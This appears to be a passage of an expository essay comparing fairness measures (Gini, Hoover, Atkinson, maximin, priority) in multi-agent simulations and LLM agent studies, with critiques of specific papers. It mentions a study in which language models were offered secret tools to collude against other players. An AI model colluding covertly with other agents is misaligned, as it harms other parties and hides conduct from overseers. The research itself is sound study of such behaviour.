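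Multiplying every payoff by 10 leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged, because the gaps between payoffs and their total grow by the same factor. Adding a constant to every payoff changes the coefficient, because it changes the total but not the gaps. Game theorists treat both changes as harmless, since neither affects which action gives the higher payoff. The table shows the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs when one agent cooperates and the other defects, with different constants added.

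| Version of the game | Payoffs | Equality (two-agent form) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard donation game, cost 1 and benefit 2 | −1, 2 | −2 |
| Tewolde and colleagues' benchmark | 0, 3 | 0 |
| Tennant and colleagues' version | 1, 4 | 0.4 |
| The same with 10 more for everyone | 11, 14 | 0.88 |

An equality figure therefore means little unless zero means something in the simulation, such as having no food.

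Scaling payoffs can still change how agents behave. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five language models play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma at ten payoff scales, from 0.01 to 1,000 times the original, and cooperation rates changed substantially. A Gini coefficient can stay the same despite such a change, because two agents get equal payoffs whether they both cooperate or both defect.

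The standard donation game also shows that the equality formula can fail when payoffs can be negative. Equality should lie between 0 and 1, but here it is −2. If both agents defect, they get 0 each and the formula divides zero by zero. Such cases arise in practice, as when McKee and colleagues' selfish populations finished Cleanup with a negative total.

*Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity* (2026), which simulates agents with different personality traits on a changing network, deals with this by summing the absolute values of the payoffs in the divisor. It also divides by N − 1 and sets inequality to 0 when all payoffs are zero. The result always lies between 0 and 1, but any pair with one gain and one loss has the maximum inequality, so 5 and −1 get the same score as 5 and −500. The study separately reports the share of agents whose cumulative payoff is negative.

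Another choice is whether to count dead agents. In the earlier example of three agents with 100, 100 and 25 units of health, one of the healthy agents steals all 25 from the weakest, which dies. Equality among the living rises from 0.78 to 0.94 because the poorest agent is no longer counted. If the dead agent is counted with a payoff of 0, equality falls to 0.63.

Economists also measure inequality with the Hoover index, which is the share of the total that would have to change hands to make everyone equal. In the group with 1, 2, 3 and 6, the mean is 3, so the richest agent would have to give away 3 of the 12 units and the index is 0.25. The Hoover index is easier to explain than the Gini coefficient, but it doesn't change when agents on the same side of the mean transfer units between themselves. If the agent with 2 gives half a unit to the agent with 1, the Gini coefficient falls from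 0.33 to 0.31 and the Hoover index stays the same.

Researchers using the Atkinson index set a parameter, ε, to express how strongly they object to inequality. They then find the payoff that, if every agent received it, would be as good as the actual distribution. For the group of four, this is 2.45 when ε is 1 (the geometric mean) and 2 when ε is 2 (the harmonic mean). The index is the proportion by which this payoff falls below the ordinary mean of 3, so it is 0.18 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. As ε grows, the equivalent payoff approaches 1, the payoff of the poorest agent. The index doesn't work with negative payoffs, and when ε is 1 or more, a single agent with a payoff of zero raises it to its maximum.

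### Equality in each round or over the whole game

Suppose two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma take turns exploiting each other, so that their payoffs alternate between (4, 1) and (1, 4). Equality is 0.4 in every round, but after ten rounds each agent has 25, and equality calculated from these cumulative payoffs is 1. If the same agent exploited the other every time, equality would be 0.4 by either method. Taking turns therefore gets the same score as constant exploitation when equality is calculated per round, and the same score as equal shares in every round when it is calculated from cumulative payoffs.

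Studies differ on this as well as on the divisor:

| Study | Payoffs compared | Lowest equality for two agents, without negative payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | Whole episode | 0.5 |
| *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* | All rounds together | 0.5 |
| Wei and colleagues | Whole episode | 0 |
| *Individual and collective gains from cooperation and reciprocity* | Everything up to the current turn | 0 |
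| Tennant and colleagues | Each round, then summed over 10,000 rounds | 0 in each round |

If every round has the same total payoff, the average of the per-round equality figures cannot be higher than the cumulative figure. When the totals vary, it can be much higher. Suppose two agents get 1 each per round for nine rounds, then one gets 90 and the other nothing in the tenth. The per-round average is 0.9, but the agents end with 99 and 9, so cumulative equality is 0.17.

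Researchers can calculate equality both from cumulative scores and as an average over separate games, then check one result against the other. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) did this in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, leaving games with totals close to zero out of the average. They offered language models secret ways to team up against other players and found that rewards became less equal when pairs used them.

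*Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle course, adopted from earlier methods of training agents to be fair. At every step, each agent's running score shrinks by a fixed proportion and its new reward is added, so recent rewards count for more than old ones. If the score halves at each step, the two agents taking turns settle at scores of 6 and 4, with the higher score going to whichever has just received 4. Equality is then 0.8. It would be closer to 1 if the scores shrank more slowly, and 0.4 if only the latest reward counted.

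The appropriate method depends on whether agents can save what they receive. An agent that can store apples loses little by waiting for its turn, but one that must eat in every round may die before its turn comes. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie raised a similar problem about human lives. If lords and peasants regularly changed places, their lives could be equally good overall despite great inequality at every moment.

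### Equality of what?

The economist Amartya Sen asked "Equality of what?" in a 1979 lecture of that title. People differ in their needs and abilities, as do simulated agents, so making them equal in one respect usually makes them unequal in another.

Cleaning the river in Cleanup earns an agent nothing, so Wei and colleagues measured equality of labour as well as equality of reward, applying the same formula to the time each agent spent cleaning. They trained pairs of agents in a version where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Pairs trained on the researchers' blend of altruism and fairness scored 0.74 for equality of labour, and both agents cleaned in nine out of ten trials. When each agent was trained on its own reward, or on the pair's average reward, the score was 0 because one agent always did all the cleaning while the other picked the apples.

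A third type of agent, which lost reward whenever its payoff differed from its partner's, did well on equality of reward but less well on equality of labour. Wei and colleagues explain that the free rider mostly let the cleaner have some of the apples instead of helping to clean. A study that measured only payoffs would have missed the unequal labour. Researchers can also equalise the number of tasks, as one benchmark for task allocation does.

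Unequal payoffs may also come from unequal opportunities. In one of Perolat and colleagues' experiments, only one of the twelve agents could fire the beam that removed others from the game. That agent learned to keep the others out of part of the orchard and collected more apples than they did. Inequality was also greater on maps where walls made it easier to shut others out. The Gini coefficient measures how unequally the apples were distributed, but not the unequal access that caused this.

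Demir and colleagues argue that comparing raw payoffs between agents with different opportunities can encourage bad behaviour. In their example, two prisoners face the prisoner's dilemma, but the second has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. Each payoff is the number of years in prison, written as a negative number. They also rescale the payoffs so that 0 is the worst result an agent can get and 1 is the best.

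| First agent, second agent | Payoffs | Gap | Rescaled payoffs | Rescaled gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −6 | 5 | 0.67, 0.67 | 0 |
| Cooperates, defects | −3, −5 | 2 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| Defects, cooperates | 0, −8 | 8 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Both defect | −2, −7 | 5 | 0.33, 0.33 | 0 |

The gap in raw payoffs is smallest when the second agent exploits the first. An agent trained to dislike inequality would therefore have an extra reason to defect in the second agent's position. After rescaling, the gap disappears when both cooperate. Demir and colleagues' method, which included this rescaling, led to cooperation faster than existing methods in their experiments with unequal agents.

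Rescaling makes it easier to tell who is cooperating, but it also treats the unequal opportunities as given. One year in prison and six years count as equal, which is reasonable only if the extra five years are fair. In longer games, Demir and colleagues set the ends of the scale at the lowest and highest running scores the agent has had so far. An agent that has always been poor may therefore be at the top of its scale while still having very little.

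Well-being also differs from consumption, because an agent may be well supplied without having consumed much. *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents* (Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri, 2025) simulates agents that gather berries. It measures both the berries an agent has eaten and its well-being, defined as how long it could survive on its current health and the berries it carries. In one setting, ordinary learning agents had a Gini coefficient of 0.20 for well-being but 0.14 for berries eaten.

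### The levelling-down objection

Judged by equality alone, payoffs of 1 and 1 rank above payoffs of 2 and 6, even though both agents are better off with the second pair. In the two-agent form, the first pair has an equality of 1 and the second has 0.5. Likewise, in the Volunteer's Dilemma, the outcome in which nobody rings the electricity company (1, 1) scores higher on equality than the one in which somebody does (2, 5).

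Wei and colleagues' results for Harvest, an orchard game like Perolat and colleagues', contain a similar case. A pair of selfish agents had an equality of 0.99 and a total reward of 0.49 per step. The pair trained on altruism and fairness had a slightly lower equality of 0.96 but a total of 0.72. These figures imply rewards of about 0.25 and 0.24 for the selfish agents, and about 0.37 and 0.35 for the others. Equality alone would favour the selfish pair, which had stripped the orchard almost bare, even though both of its members got less than either member of the other pair. (Wei and colleagues used only one random seed here, so the difference in equality may be down to chance.)

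The philosopher Derek Parfit named this problem the levelling-down objection in *Equality or Priority?*, a lecture he gave in 1991. The objection is aimed at the view that equality is good in itself, and it can be set out as follows:

1. If equality is good in itself, making an outcome more equal makes it better in at least one respect.
2. Going from 2, 6 to 1, 1 makes the outcome more equal.
3. So if equality is good in itself, this change is an improvement in at least one respect.
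4. But the change is worse for both agents, and a change that is better for nobody cannot be an improvement in any respect.
5. Therefore equality is not good in itself.

Many egalitarians accept the third step but point out that they also value things other than equality. The change makes the outcome more equal, but the agents lose 6 of their 8 units. On this view, that loss far outweighs the gain in equality, so 2, 6 is better overall. This is a good defence of equality as one value among several, but not of a score that consists only of equality. Such a score needs another measure as well, which is one reason some researchers multiply total welfare by equality.

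The philosopher Larry Temkin rejects premise 4. He imagines an afterlife in which sinners are better off than saints. Many people would find something bad about this even if no alternative was better for anyone. If they're right, an outcome can be better in one respect without being better for anybody. Similarly, if a thief in a simulation pays a fine that nobody receives, someone who thinks thieves shouldn't profit may see some good in the fine. But this reply shows only that premise 4 is too broad, and a critic can still doubt that equality is one of the exceptions.

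Other egalitarians limit the first step instead. Andrew Mason defends a conditional view on which equality is valuable only when it benefits someone. Going from 2, 6 to 4, 4 would count as an improvement because the poorer agent gains, while going to 1, 1 would not. Still other egalitarians object only to how inequality comes about, for instance through discrimination. The levelling-down objection does not apply to them, but they would have little use for the Gini coefficient because it does not measure how agents treated each other.

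Parfit suggested that people who seem to care about equality may really care about the badly off. On this view, which he called the Priority View, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, regardless of how well off other people are. He compared the badly off to people at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe, but not because other people are lower down.

One way to quantify priority is to add the square roots of the payoffs, so that each additional unit an agent receives counts for less than the one before. The payoffs (1, 1) score 2, (2, 6) score about 3.86, and (4, 4) score 4. For a given total, equal shares score highest, but making everyone worse off never raises the score.

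A drawback is that priority depends on how well off agents are in absolute terms, so the ranking of outcomes can change with where the scale begins. By this formula, payoffs of 2 and 5 are better than 3 and 3 (3.65 against 3.46). If every payoff is 2 lower, the equal outcome is better, since 1 and 1 score 2 while 0 and 3 score 1.73. An egalitarian can also object that the Priority View overlooks the complaint a person may have about having less than a neighbour for no good reason, even if neither of them is badly off.

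### The minimum payoff

The minimum payoff is the payoff of the worst-off agent. It is 1 for the group with payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and it ranks payoffs of 2 and 6 above payoffs of 1 and 1. Unlike the Gini coefficient, it still makes sense when payoffs are negative, and adding the same constant to every payoff doesn't change its ranking of outcomes.

Maximin is the rule of choosing the outcome with the highest minimum. It gives the worst-off agent absolute priority, so 2, 2 ranks above 1.9, 100. It also ranks 2, 2 and 2, 6 equally, although the second is a Pareto improvement (one agent is better off and none is worse off). A common refinement, leximin, breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off agents, then the third, and so on. In large groups, the minimum may depend on a single unlucky agent.

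Making rewards equal is easy to confuse with raising the lowest reward. Wei and colleagues trained their agents on a formula with a fairness setting, and they describe an agent with this setting at minus infinity as pursuing completely equal rewards. But at that limit, for positive rewards, the formula gives the lowest reward, so the agent would prefer rewards of 2 and 6 to rewards of 1 and 1, even though only the second pair is equal.

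Taking the minimum payoff in each round can rank outcomes differently from taking it over the whole game. Tennant and colleagues add up the lower payoff from each round. Under this measure, two agents that take turns exploiting each other score 1 per round, while two agents that always defect score 2. If each agent's payoffs are added up before taking the minimum, the agents taking turns score higher, because each averages 2.5 per round.

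Computer scientists often call maximin "Rawlsian", after the philosopher John Rawls. His difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. But Rawls was writing about the basic institutions of a society, not individual acts, and he gave basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity priority over the difference principle. He also measured advantage by goods such as income and wealth, over a whole life. A simulation that measures the payoff of the worst-off agent at each step uses only a small part of his theory.

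### RAWL·E

Woodgate and colleagues tested whether agents trained to look after the worst off would create a fairer society. Their method, RAWL·E, adds an "ethics module" to an ordinary learning agent. The module compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after each action. In the experiments, the agent received a bonus of 0.4 if the minimum rose and a penalty of 0.4 if it could have raised the minimum but did not.

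Four agents were on a grid with 12 berries. They could move, eat a berry or throw one to another agent, and a new berry grew whenever an agent ate one. Two settings gave agents a reason to share. In the "capabilities harvest", tall agents could see only the berries in trees and short agents only those on the ground. In the "allotment harvest", each agent could pick berries only in its own plot, and some plots had more berries than others.

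The baseline agents had no ethics module, but they were not purely selfish, since they earned 0.5 for throwing a berry to another agent. They earned 1 for finding a berry and 1 for eating one. Woodgate and colleagues lowered these two rewards to 0.8 for RAWL·E agents so that the bonus wouldn't give them an advantage. The researchers ran each society 2,000 times, for up to 50 steps per run. The table gives the averages, including those for the capabilities harvest, which come from the longer version of the paper.

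| Measure | Capabilities: baseline | Capabilities: RAWL·E | Allotment: baseline | Allotment: RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gini, well-being | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gini, berries eaten | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Minimum well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Minimum berries eaten | 3.62 | 3.98 | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Total berries eaten | 16.52 | 16.96 | 18.94 | 20.60 |
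| Steps survived | 38.07 | 40.50 | 47.36 | 48.19 |

The largest effect was on minimum well-being, which rose by about a third in the capabilities harvest and about half in the allotment harvest. RAWL·E agents were trained to improve this measure. The fall in inequality is more informative, because their bonus did not depend on the Gini coefficient. They also threw berries more readily. In the capabilities harvest, they developed a general rule to throw berries when their health was high, while the baseline agents' rules for throwing were narrower.

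Levelling down doesn't explain the lower inequality. The combined well-being of the three better-off agents (the total minus the minimum) rose from 44.3 to 49.0 in the allotment harvest. It stayed at 29.4 in the capabilities harvest, so practically the whole improvement there went to the worst-off agent.

The evidence that RAWL·E societies were richer or longer-lived is weaker. Total well-being rose by 16% in the allotment harvest but by 5% in the capabilities harvest. The differences in berries eaten, both in total and by the agent that ate least, were not statistically significant, but Woodgate and colleagues cite higher consumption in their summary as the sign of improved welfare. RAWL·E societies did survive significantly longer, but Woodgate and colleagues call this effect negligible, and with 2,000 runs even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

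The society with the ethics module also had a lower reward for eating, 0.8 instead of 1, while the reward for throwing stayed at 0.5. This makes generosity relatively more attractive even without the module. A third society with the lower reward but no module would have shown how much the change in reward mattered.

The published settings are also inconsistent with the results. Agents are said to start with 5 units of health and lose 0.01 per step, so after 50 steps they would all still be alive, with at least 450 steps left to live. But the reported minimum is around 10 steps, and the average run ended before step 50, which should happen only when all the agents are dead. The simulation must have used different values or included some other loss of health. The comparison between the two societies can still be valid if both ran under the same conditions, but readers can't tell how much longer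 an agent could live with a well-being of 10.82 than with one of 7.18.

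## When the measures agree and when they conflict

The table below gives self-gain, other-gain, total welfare, equality and the minimum payoff for every outcome of the three small games. Equality is in the two-agent form.

| Game | Judged agent, other agent | Self-gain | Other-gain | Total | Equality | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperates, cooperates | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
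| | Cooperates, defects | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| | Defects, cooperates | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| | Defects, defects | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | Cooperates, cooperates | 4 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| | Cooperates, defects | 2 | 5 | 7 | 0.57 | 2 |
| | Defects, cooperates | 5 | 2 | 7 | 0.57 | 2 |
| | Defects, defects | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperates, cooperates | 5 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 5 |
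| | Cooperates, defects | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| | Defects, cooperates | 4 | 1 | 5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| | Defects, defects | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Mutual cooperation has the highest total and the highest minimum in all three games, and no outcome is more equal. When two agents settle on it, an observer can't tell whether they care about the total, about equal shares or about the worse-off agent. In the Stag Hunt they may not care about each other at all, since mutual cooperation also gives each agent its own highest possible payoff, 5.

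The measures conflict on the other outcomes. Mutual defection is just as equal as mutual cooperation, even in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where both agents get 1 instead of 4. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one-sided cooperation has a higher total than mutual defection (5 against 4) but a lower minimum (1 against 2), and the same is true in the Stag Hunt. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, one-sided cooperation has both a higher total and a higher minimum, and only equality ranks mutual defection higher.

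An agent chooses only its own action, not the outcome, so the next table lists the action that scores higher on each measure, given what the other agent does.

| Game | Other agent | Self-gain | Other-gain | Total | Equality | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperates | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| | Defects | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |
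| Volunteer's Dilemma | Cooperates | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| | Defects | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperates | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| | Defects | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Defect |

If the partner cooperates, an observer can learn at most whether the agent is an egoist. Some of the language models that Backmann and colleagues tested cooperated at a cost to themselves, and a model that does this could be following any of the other four measures.

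More of the measures diverge when the partner defects, but self-gain and the minimum then always favour the same action. In these games an agent's payoff is never higher than a defecting partner's, so the minimum is always the agent's own payoff. An observer therefore has to see how an agent treats a cooperator to tell whether it is an egoist or cares about the worst off.

Cooperation scores higher on both other-gain and total welfare in all six situations, so a single move in these games, unlike the wasteful gift, cannot distinguish an altruist from a utilitarian.

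### Conditions for agreement

In their interdependence theory, Kelley and Thibaut use the term "correspondence of outcomes" for the extent to which two people's payoffs rise and fall together. A simple measure is the correlation between two agents' payoffs across the outcomes of a game. It is 1 if the payoffs always move together in proportion, and −1 if one agent's gain is always a proportional loss for the other.

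In a team game, all N agents receive the same payoff x, so their payoffs have a correlation of 1. Self-gain and the minimum are both x, other-gain is (N − 1)x, and total welfare is Nx. All four increase with x, so they rank outcomes the same way. Equality is 1 whenever x is positive, so it cannot rank those outcomes.

Self-gain and other-gain conflict completely when two agents divide a fixed total T. Other-gain is T minus self-gain, so whatever one agent gains the other loses, and total welfare is the same for every outcome. Equality and the minimum still agree, because equality is 1 − gap/T and the minimum is (T − gap)/2, and both fall as the gap between the agents' shares widens. Thefts and gifts of health in Spronck and Berendsen's grid world divide a fixed total in this way, at least until an agent dies.

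The three small games lie in between. The correlation is −0.8 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.1 in both the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. In the Stag Hunt, all five measures peak at mutual cooperation, but in the Volunteer's Dilemma self-gain peaks when the agent exploits its partner. Correspondence summarises the whole payoff table, so two games can have the same correspondence even if the measures agree about the best outcome in only one of them.

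Total welfare, equality and the minimum always agree about the best outcome if the outcome with the highest total is an equal split. An equal split has an equality of 1 by definition. It also gives everyone exactly the average, which in this case is the highest average of any outcome. Since the minimum can never be higher than the average, no other outcome can have a higher minimum. In all three games, mutual cooperation has the highest total and is an equal split.

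Equal splits tend to give the highest total payoff when agents are alike and returns diminish. Suppose two agents divide 16 units of food, and each agent's payoff is the square root of the food it gets. Giving everything to one agent produces a total payoff of 4, while giving each agent 8 units produces about 2.83 + 2.83 = 5.66. Moving a little food from the agent with more to the agent with less raises the second agent's payoff by more than it lowers the first's, so the total rises until the shares are equal.

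The same result holds for any set of possible payoffs that is symmetric and contains the midpoint between any two of its points. Symmetric means that if the agents can get (a, b), they can also get (b, a). If (a, b) has the highest total, then (b, a) has the same total, and the midpoint between them gives each agent (a + b)/2. This midpoint is an equal split with the highest total.

With increasing returns, the measures no longer agree. If payoffs were the square of the food instead of the square root, giving all 16 units to one agent would produce a total of 256, twice as much as equal shares. Specialisation can also make the measures disagree, as it did in McKee and colleagues' all-altruist populations.

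Differences between agents can also make the measures conflict. In Demir and colleagues' example where the second prisoner has a previous conviction, the total is highest when both cooperate (−7 years, against −8 when only one does). But the minimum is highest when the second prisoner defects and the first cooperates, because the longest sentence is then five years instead of six. A utilitarian would recommend that both cooperate, whereas someone concerned only with the worst-off agent would want the second to defect.

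### The price of fairness

Suppose that one of the two agents dividing the food gets twice the payoff from any given share, so its payoff is twice the square root of its share. The total payoff is highest when this more efficient agent gets 12.8 of the 16 units. The payoffs are then 7.16 and 1.79, with a total of 8.94 before rounding. To equalise the payoffs, the efficient agent must get only 3.2 units, which gives each agent a payoff of 3.58 and lowers the total to 7.16. This division also makes the lowest payoff as high as possible.

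In operations research, the price of fairness is the share of the highest possible total that is lost by choosing a fair outcome. In this example, it is (8.94 − 7.16)/8.94, or 20%.

Suppose the highest payoff each of two agents can get is 1, neither payoff can be negative, and the agents can mix any two outcomes in any proportion, for instance by alternating between them. Choosing the outcome with the highest minimum payoff then reduces the total payoff by at most one ninth of its maximum.

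To see why, let the outcome with the highest total be (a, b), with a at least as large as b. In the worst case, the outcome that gives the second agent 1 leaves the first with nothing. Mixing the two outcomes, with a weight of 1/(1 + a − b) on the first, gives both agents a/(1 + a − b). The total of this equal outcome, as a fraction of the highest total, is

2a ÷ [(1 + a − b)(a + b)].

Its smallest possible value is 8/9, when a is 1 and b is 1/2. For these values, the highest total is 3/2, and the equal outcome gives each agent 2/3.

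The ceiling does not apply to the food example, because the efficient agent could get 8 by eating everything and the other agent only 4. It also does not apply when agents can't mix outcomes. If the only options are (1, 1) and (100, 0), choosing the higher minimum makes the total 98% lower. An observer who sees only the choice of (1, 1) can't tell how much was given up for fairness, so a study that reports equality or the minimum should also report the highest available total.

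### Four measures, four choices

In a game with more than two actions, the measures can conflict almost completely. Suppose the judged agent can choose among four pairs of payoffs, with its own payoff listed first.

| Option | Self-gain | Other-gain | Total | Equality | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 1, 10 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 0.18 | 1 |
| 4, 8 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 0.67 | 4 |
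| 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 3 |

An egoist would choose (9, 1), an altruist (1, 10), a utilitarian (4, 8) and somebody who cared only about equality (3, 3). The utilitarian's choice also has the highest minimum. If (5, 6) were available as well, it would have the highest minimum, 5, and the other four choices would stay the same, so a different option would come first on each of the five measures.

The disagreements differ in kind. Moving from (4, 8) to (5, 6) makes one agent better off and the other worse off, so people can reasonably differ about it. The move reduces the total from 12 to 11, or about 8%. Choosing (3, 3) would be levelling down, because it halves the original total and leaves both agents worse off than either of the other two options.

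With two agents, the minimum is half the total multiplied by equality. For example, (4, 8) gives 12 × 0.667 ÷ 2 = 4. An outcome with a higher total and higher equality must therefore also have a higher minimum. This does not always hold with three agents. Payoffs of 1, 6 and 6 have a higher total than 2, 2 and 8 (13 against 12) and higher equality (0.74 against 0.67, using the general Gini formula), but a lower minimum (1 against 2).

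### Agents with moral rewards

Tennant and colleagues trained agents on several of these measures and let them play one another. They compared six types of agent, which differed only in the reward they learned from.

| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff |
| Utilitarian | The sum of both payoffs |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against an agent that cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
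| Virtue-equality | The equality of the two payoffs |
| Virtue-kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Virtue-mixed | Half the equality reward plus half a kindness reward of 1 |

Every type played every type, including its own, in all three games. Each pairing lasted 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated it 100 times. Agents could see what both players had done in the previous round. They acted at random at first and did so less often as they learned.

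In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the selfish agents learned to defect against everyone. The Utilitarian, Deontological, Virtue-kindness and Virtue-mixed agents learned to cooperate with everyone, including the selfish agents, which exploited them in every run. The Virtue-equality agents defected against selfish agents, which gives more equal payoffs than cooperating with a defector.

The payoffs at the end of learning show that the measures conflict. The figures below are per round and follow from the game's payoffs.

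| Pair in the Prisoner's Dilemma | Total | Equality | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents of the four cooperative types | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| One selfish agent and one of a cooperative type | 5 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Two selfish agents, or one selfish and one Virtue-equality | 4 | 1 | 2 |

Whether replacing one of two selfish agents with a utilitarian is an improvement depends on the measure. The replacement raises the total from 4 to 5 but lowers equality and halves the minimum. The remaining selfish agent gains 2, while the utilitarian gets 1 less than the agent it replaced.

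The Virtue-equality agents were the least predictable. When they played each other, they ended in mutual defection in 50% of runs in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 40% in the Volunteer's Dilemma and 48% in the Stag Hunt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also exploited the four cooperative types in 15–20% of runs. Tennant and colleagues attribute this to unfinished learning, and longer runs did slowly lead the agents to cooperate. This explains the exploitation well, since exploiting a cooperator earns an equality reward of only 0.4 when cooperating would earn 1. It is less convincing for mutual defection, which already earns the maximum, so two such agents cannot increase their reward by changing their behaviour.

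Selfish agents treated others better in the other two games. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, they ended up cooperating with the four cooperative types in over 40% of runs and exploiting them in 56–57%. In the Stag Hunt, they cooperated in over 55% and exploited in up to 43%. The exploitation in the Stag Hunt is odd because it gave the selfish agent 4, while cooperating would have given it 5. Agents may therefore fail to learn an action even when all five measures favour it.

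The early random play may partly explain this. Against a partner that cooperates half the time, a selfish agent in the Stag Hunt averages 3 whether it cooperates or defects, and the same is true of the Volunteer's Dilemma. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting earns 1 more on average from the start.

Total welfare, equality and the minimum payoff, each summed over all 10,000 rounds, were highest for pairings of the four cooperative types in all three games. The Utilitarian agents did not produce higher total welfare than the Deontological or Virtue-kindness agents, whose rewards ignore payoffs. Outcome measures cannot distinguish following a norm from maximising total welfare when both lead to the same actions.

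These sums include the random early rounds, which narrows the differences. If random play declines evenly over the whole game, an agent that prefers to cooperate from the start will cooperate in only about 75% of rounds. Two such agents would total about 55,000 in the Prisoner's Dilemma instead of 60,000, and two agents that preferred to defect would total about 45,000 instead of 40,000.

Tennant and colleagues also report that the total was lower in the Stag Hunt than in the other games, which is hard to reconcile with the payoffs. The cooperative types ended up cooperating with each other in every run, and mutual cooperation is worth 10 per round in the Stag Hunt, 8 in the Volunteer's Dilemma and 6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

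The Virtue-mixed agents behaved almost exactly like the Virtue-kindness agents because giving equality half the weight was not enough to change their choice. Against a defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mixed agent receives 0.7 for cooperating (0.2 for equality and 0.5 for kindness) and 0.5 for defecting, all of it for equality.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) then moved from pairs to populations in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*. They put 16 agents together and let each choose a partner after seeing everyone's last move. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each of the other eight types. Four of the nine types were antisocial, such as an anti-Utilitarian agent that learns to minimise the total payoff. Certain moral types were able to steer selfish agents towards cooperation. Choosing partners can give selfish agents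 a reason to look cooperative, because others may then pick them more often, but it also helps them find cooperators to exploit.

The payoffs in this study sharpen the conflict between total and minimum. Exploitation gives 4 and 0 instead of 4 and 1, and mutual defection gives 1 each instead of 2. Compared with mutual defection, one-sided cooperation now doubles the total from 2 to 4 but leaves the cooperator with nothing. Equality is an even worse guide, because two anti-Utilitarian agents that both defect would reach the lowest total in the game and still have a perfect equality of 1.

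In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi used deontological and utilitarian rewards to fine-tune a language model. Their 2025 workshop paper, *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, proposes combining predefined rewards like these with reward models learned from data.

### Egoists, altruists and utilitarians in Sugarscape

An egoist might accept all of this and still argue that self-gain and total welfare stop conflicting in the long run, because selfish societies ruin themselves. Researchers at Seattle University and elsewhere have found evidence that seems to support this. They use Sugarscape, Epstein and Axtell's simulated world, in which agents move around a grid to gather sugar and spice and die if they run out of either.

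Kremer-Herman, Gupta and Severson (2024), in *Blueprints for Machine Ethics*, gave the agents a decision rule based on Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. Before moving, an agent estimates how each possible move would change its own happiness and that of the others affected, mainly through the sugar and spice they would gain. It then chooses the move with the highest value of

s × own happiness + (1 − s) × others' happiness.

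The selfishness factor s is 1 for an egoist, 0 for an altruist and 0.5 for a utilitarian. Each simulation starts with 250 agents and lasts 5,000 steps, and agents live for up to 100 steps. They can trade, lend, breed, catch diseases and kill members of other tribes for their resources.

In *The Need for Greed in Artificial Decisionmakers*, Kremer-Herman and Gupta ran 100 societies at each level of selfishness, with all agents in a society at the same level.

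| Selfishness factor | Extinct (%) | Larger than at the start (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (altruist) | 67 | 31 |
| 0.01–0.05 | 1 | 99 |
| 0.50 (utilitarian) | 0 | 100 |
| 0.76–0.80 | 1 | 99 |
| 0.81–0.85 | 5.2 | 94.8 |
| 0.86–0.90 | 21 | 77.2 |
| 0.91–0.95 | 56 | 42.4 |
| 1 (egoist) | 62 | 36 |

Egoist societies mostly collapsed because agents killed one another for resources. Altruist societies collapsed because agents gave no weight to their own survival and would starve rather than slightly inconvenience a neighbour. A selfishness factor of 0.01 was enough to prevent most of this.

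Societies survived across a wide range of factors, so their agents didn't need to weigh everyone equally. An agent with a factor of 0.8 counts itself four times as much as each neighbour, so five equally affected neighbours can still outweigh it. At 0.95, it takes twenty neighbours. This may be why societies coped with moderate selfishness but failed quickly beyond it.

In the larger study of 500 starting positions, utilitarian populations were more than three times the size of the others, and total wealth rose with population. Utilitarian agents also lived longer, but were poorer on average than agents in any other society. Kremer-Herman and Gupta, who found the same pattern, describe agents in egalitarian societies as content with less. A simpler explanation is that more agents were sharing the same land, while in the selfish and altruist societies the poorest had died and dropped out of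 the average. Self-gain therefore fell as total welfare rose if it is measured by the average wealth of survivors, but rose with total welfare if it is measured by life expectancy.

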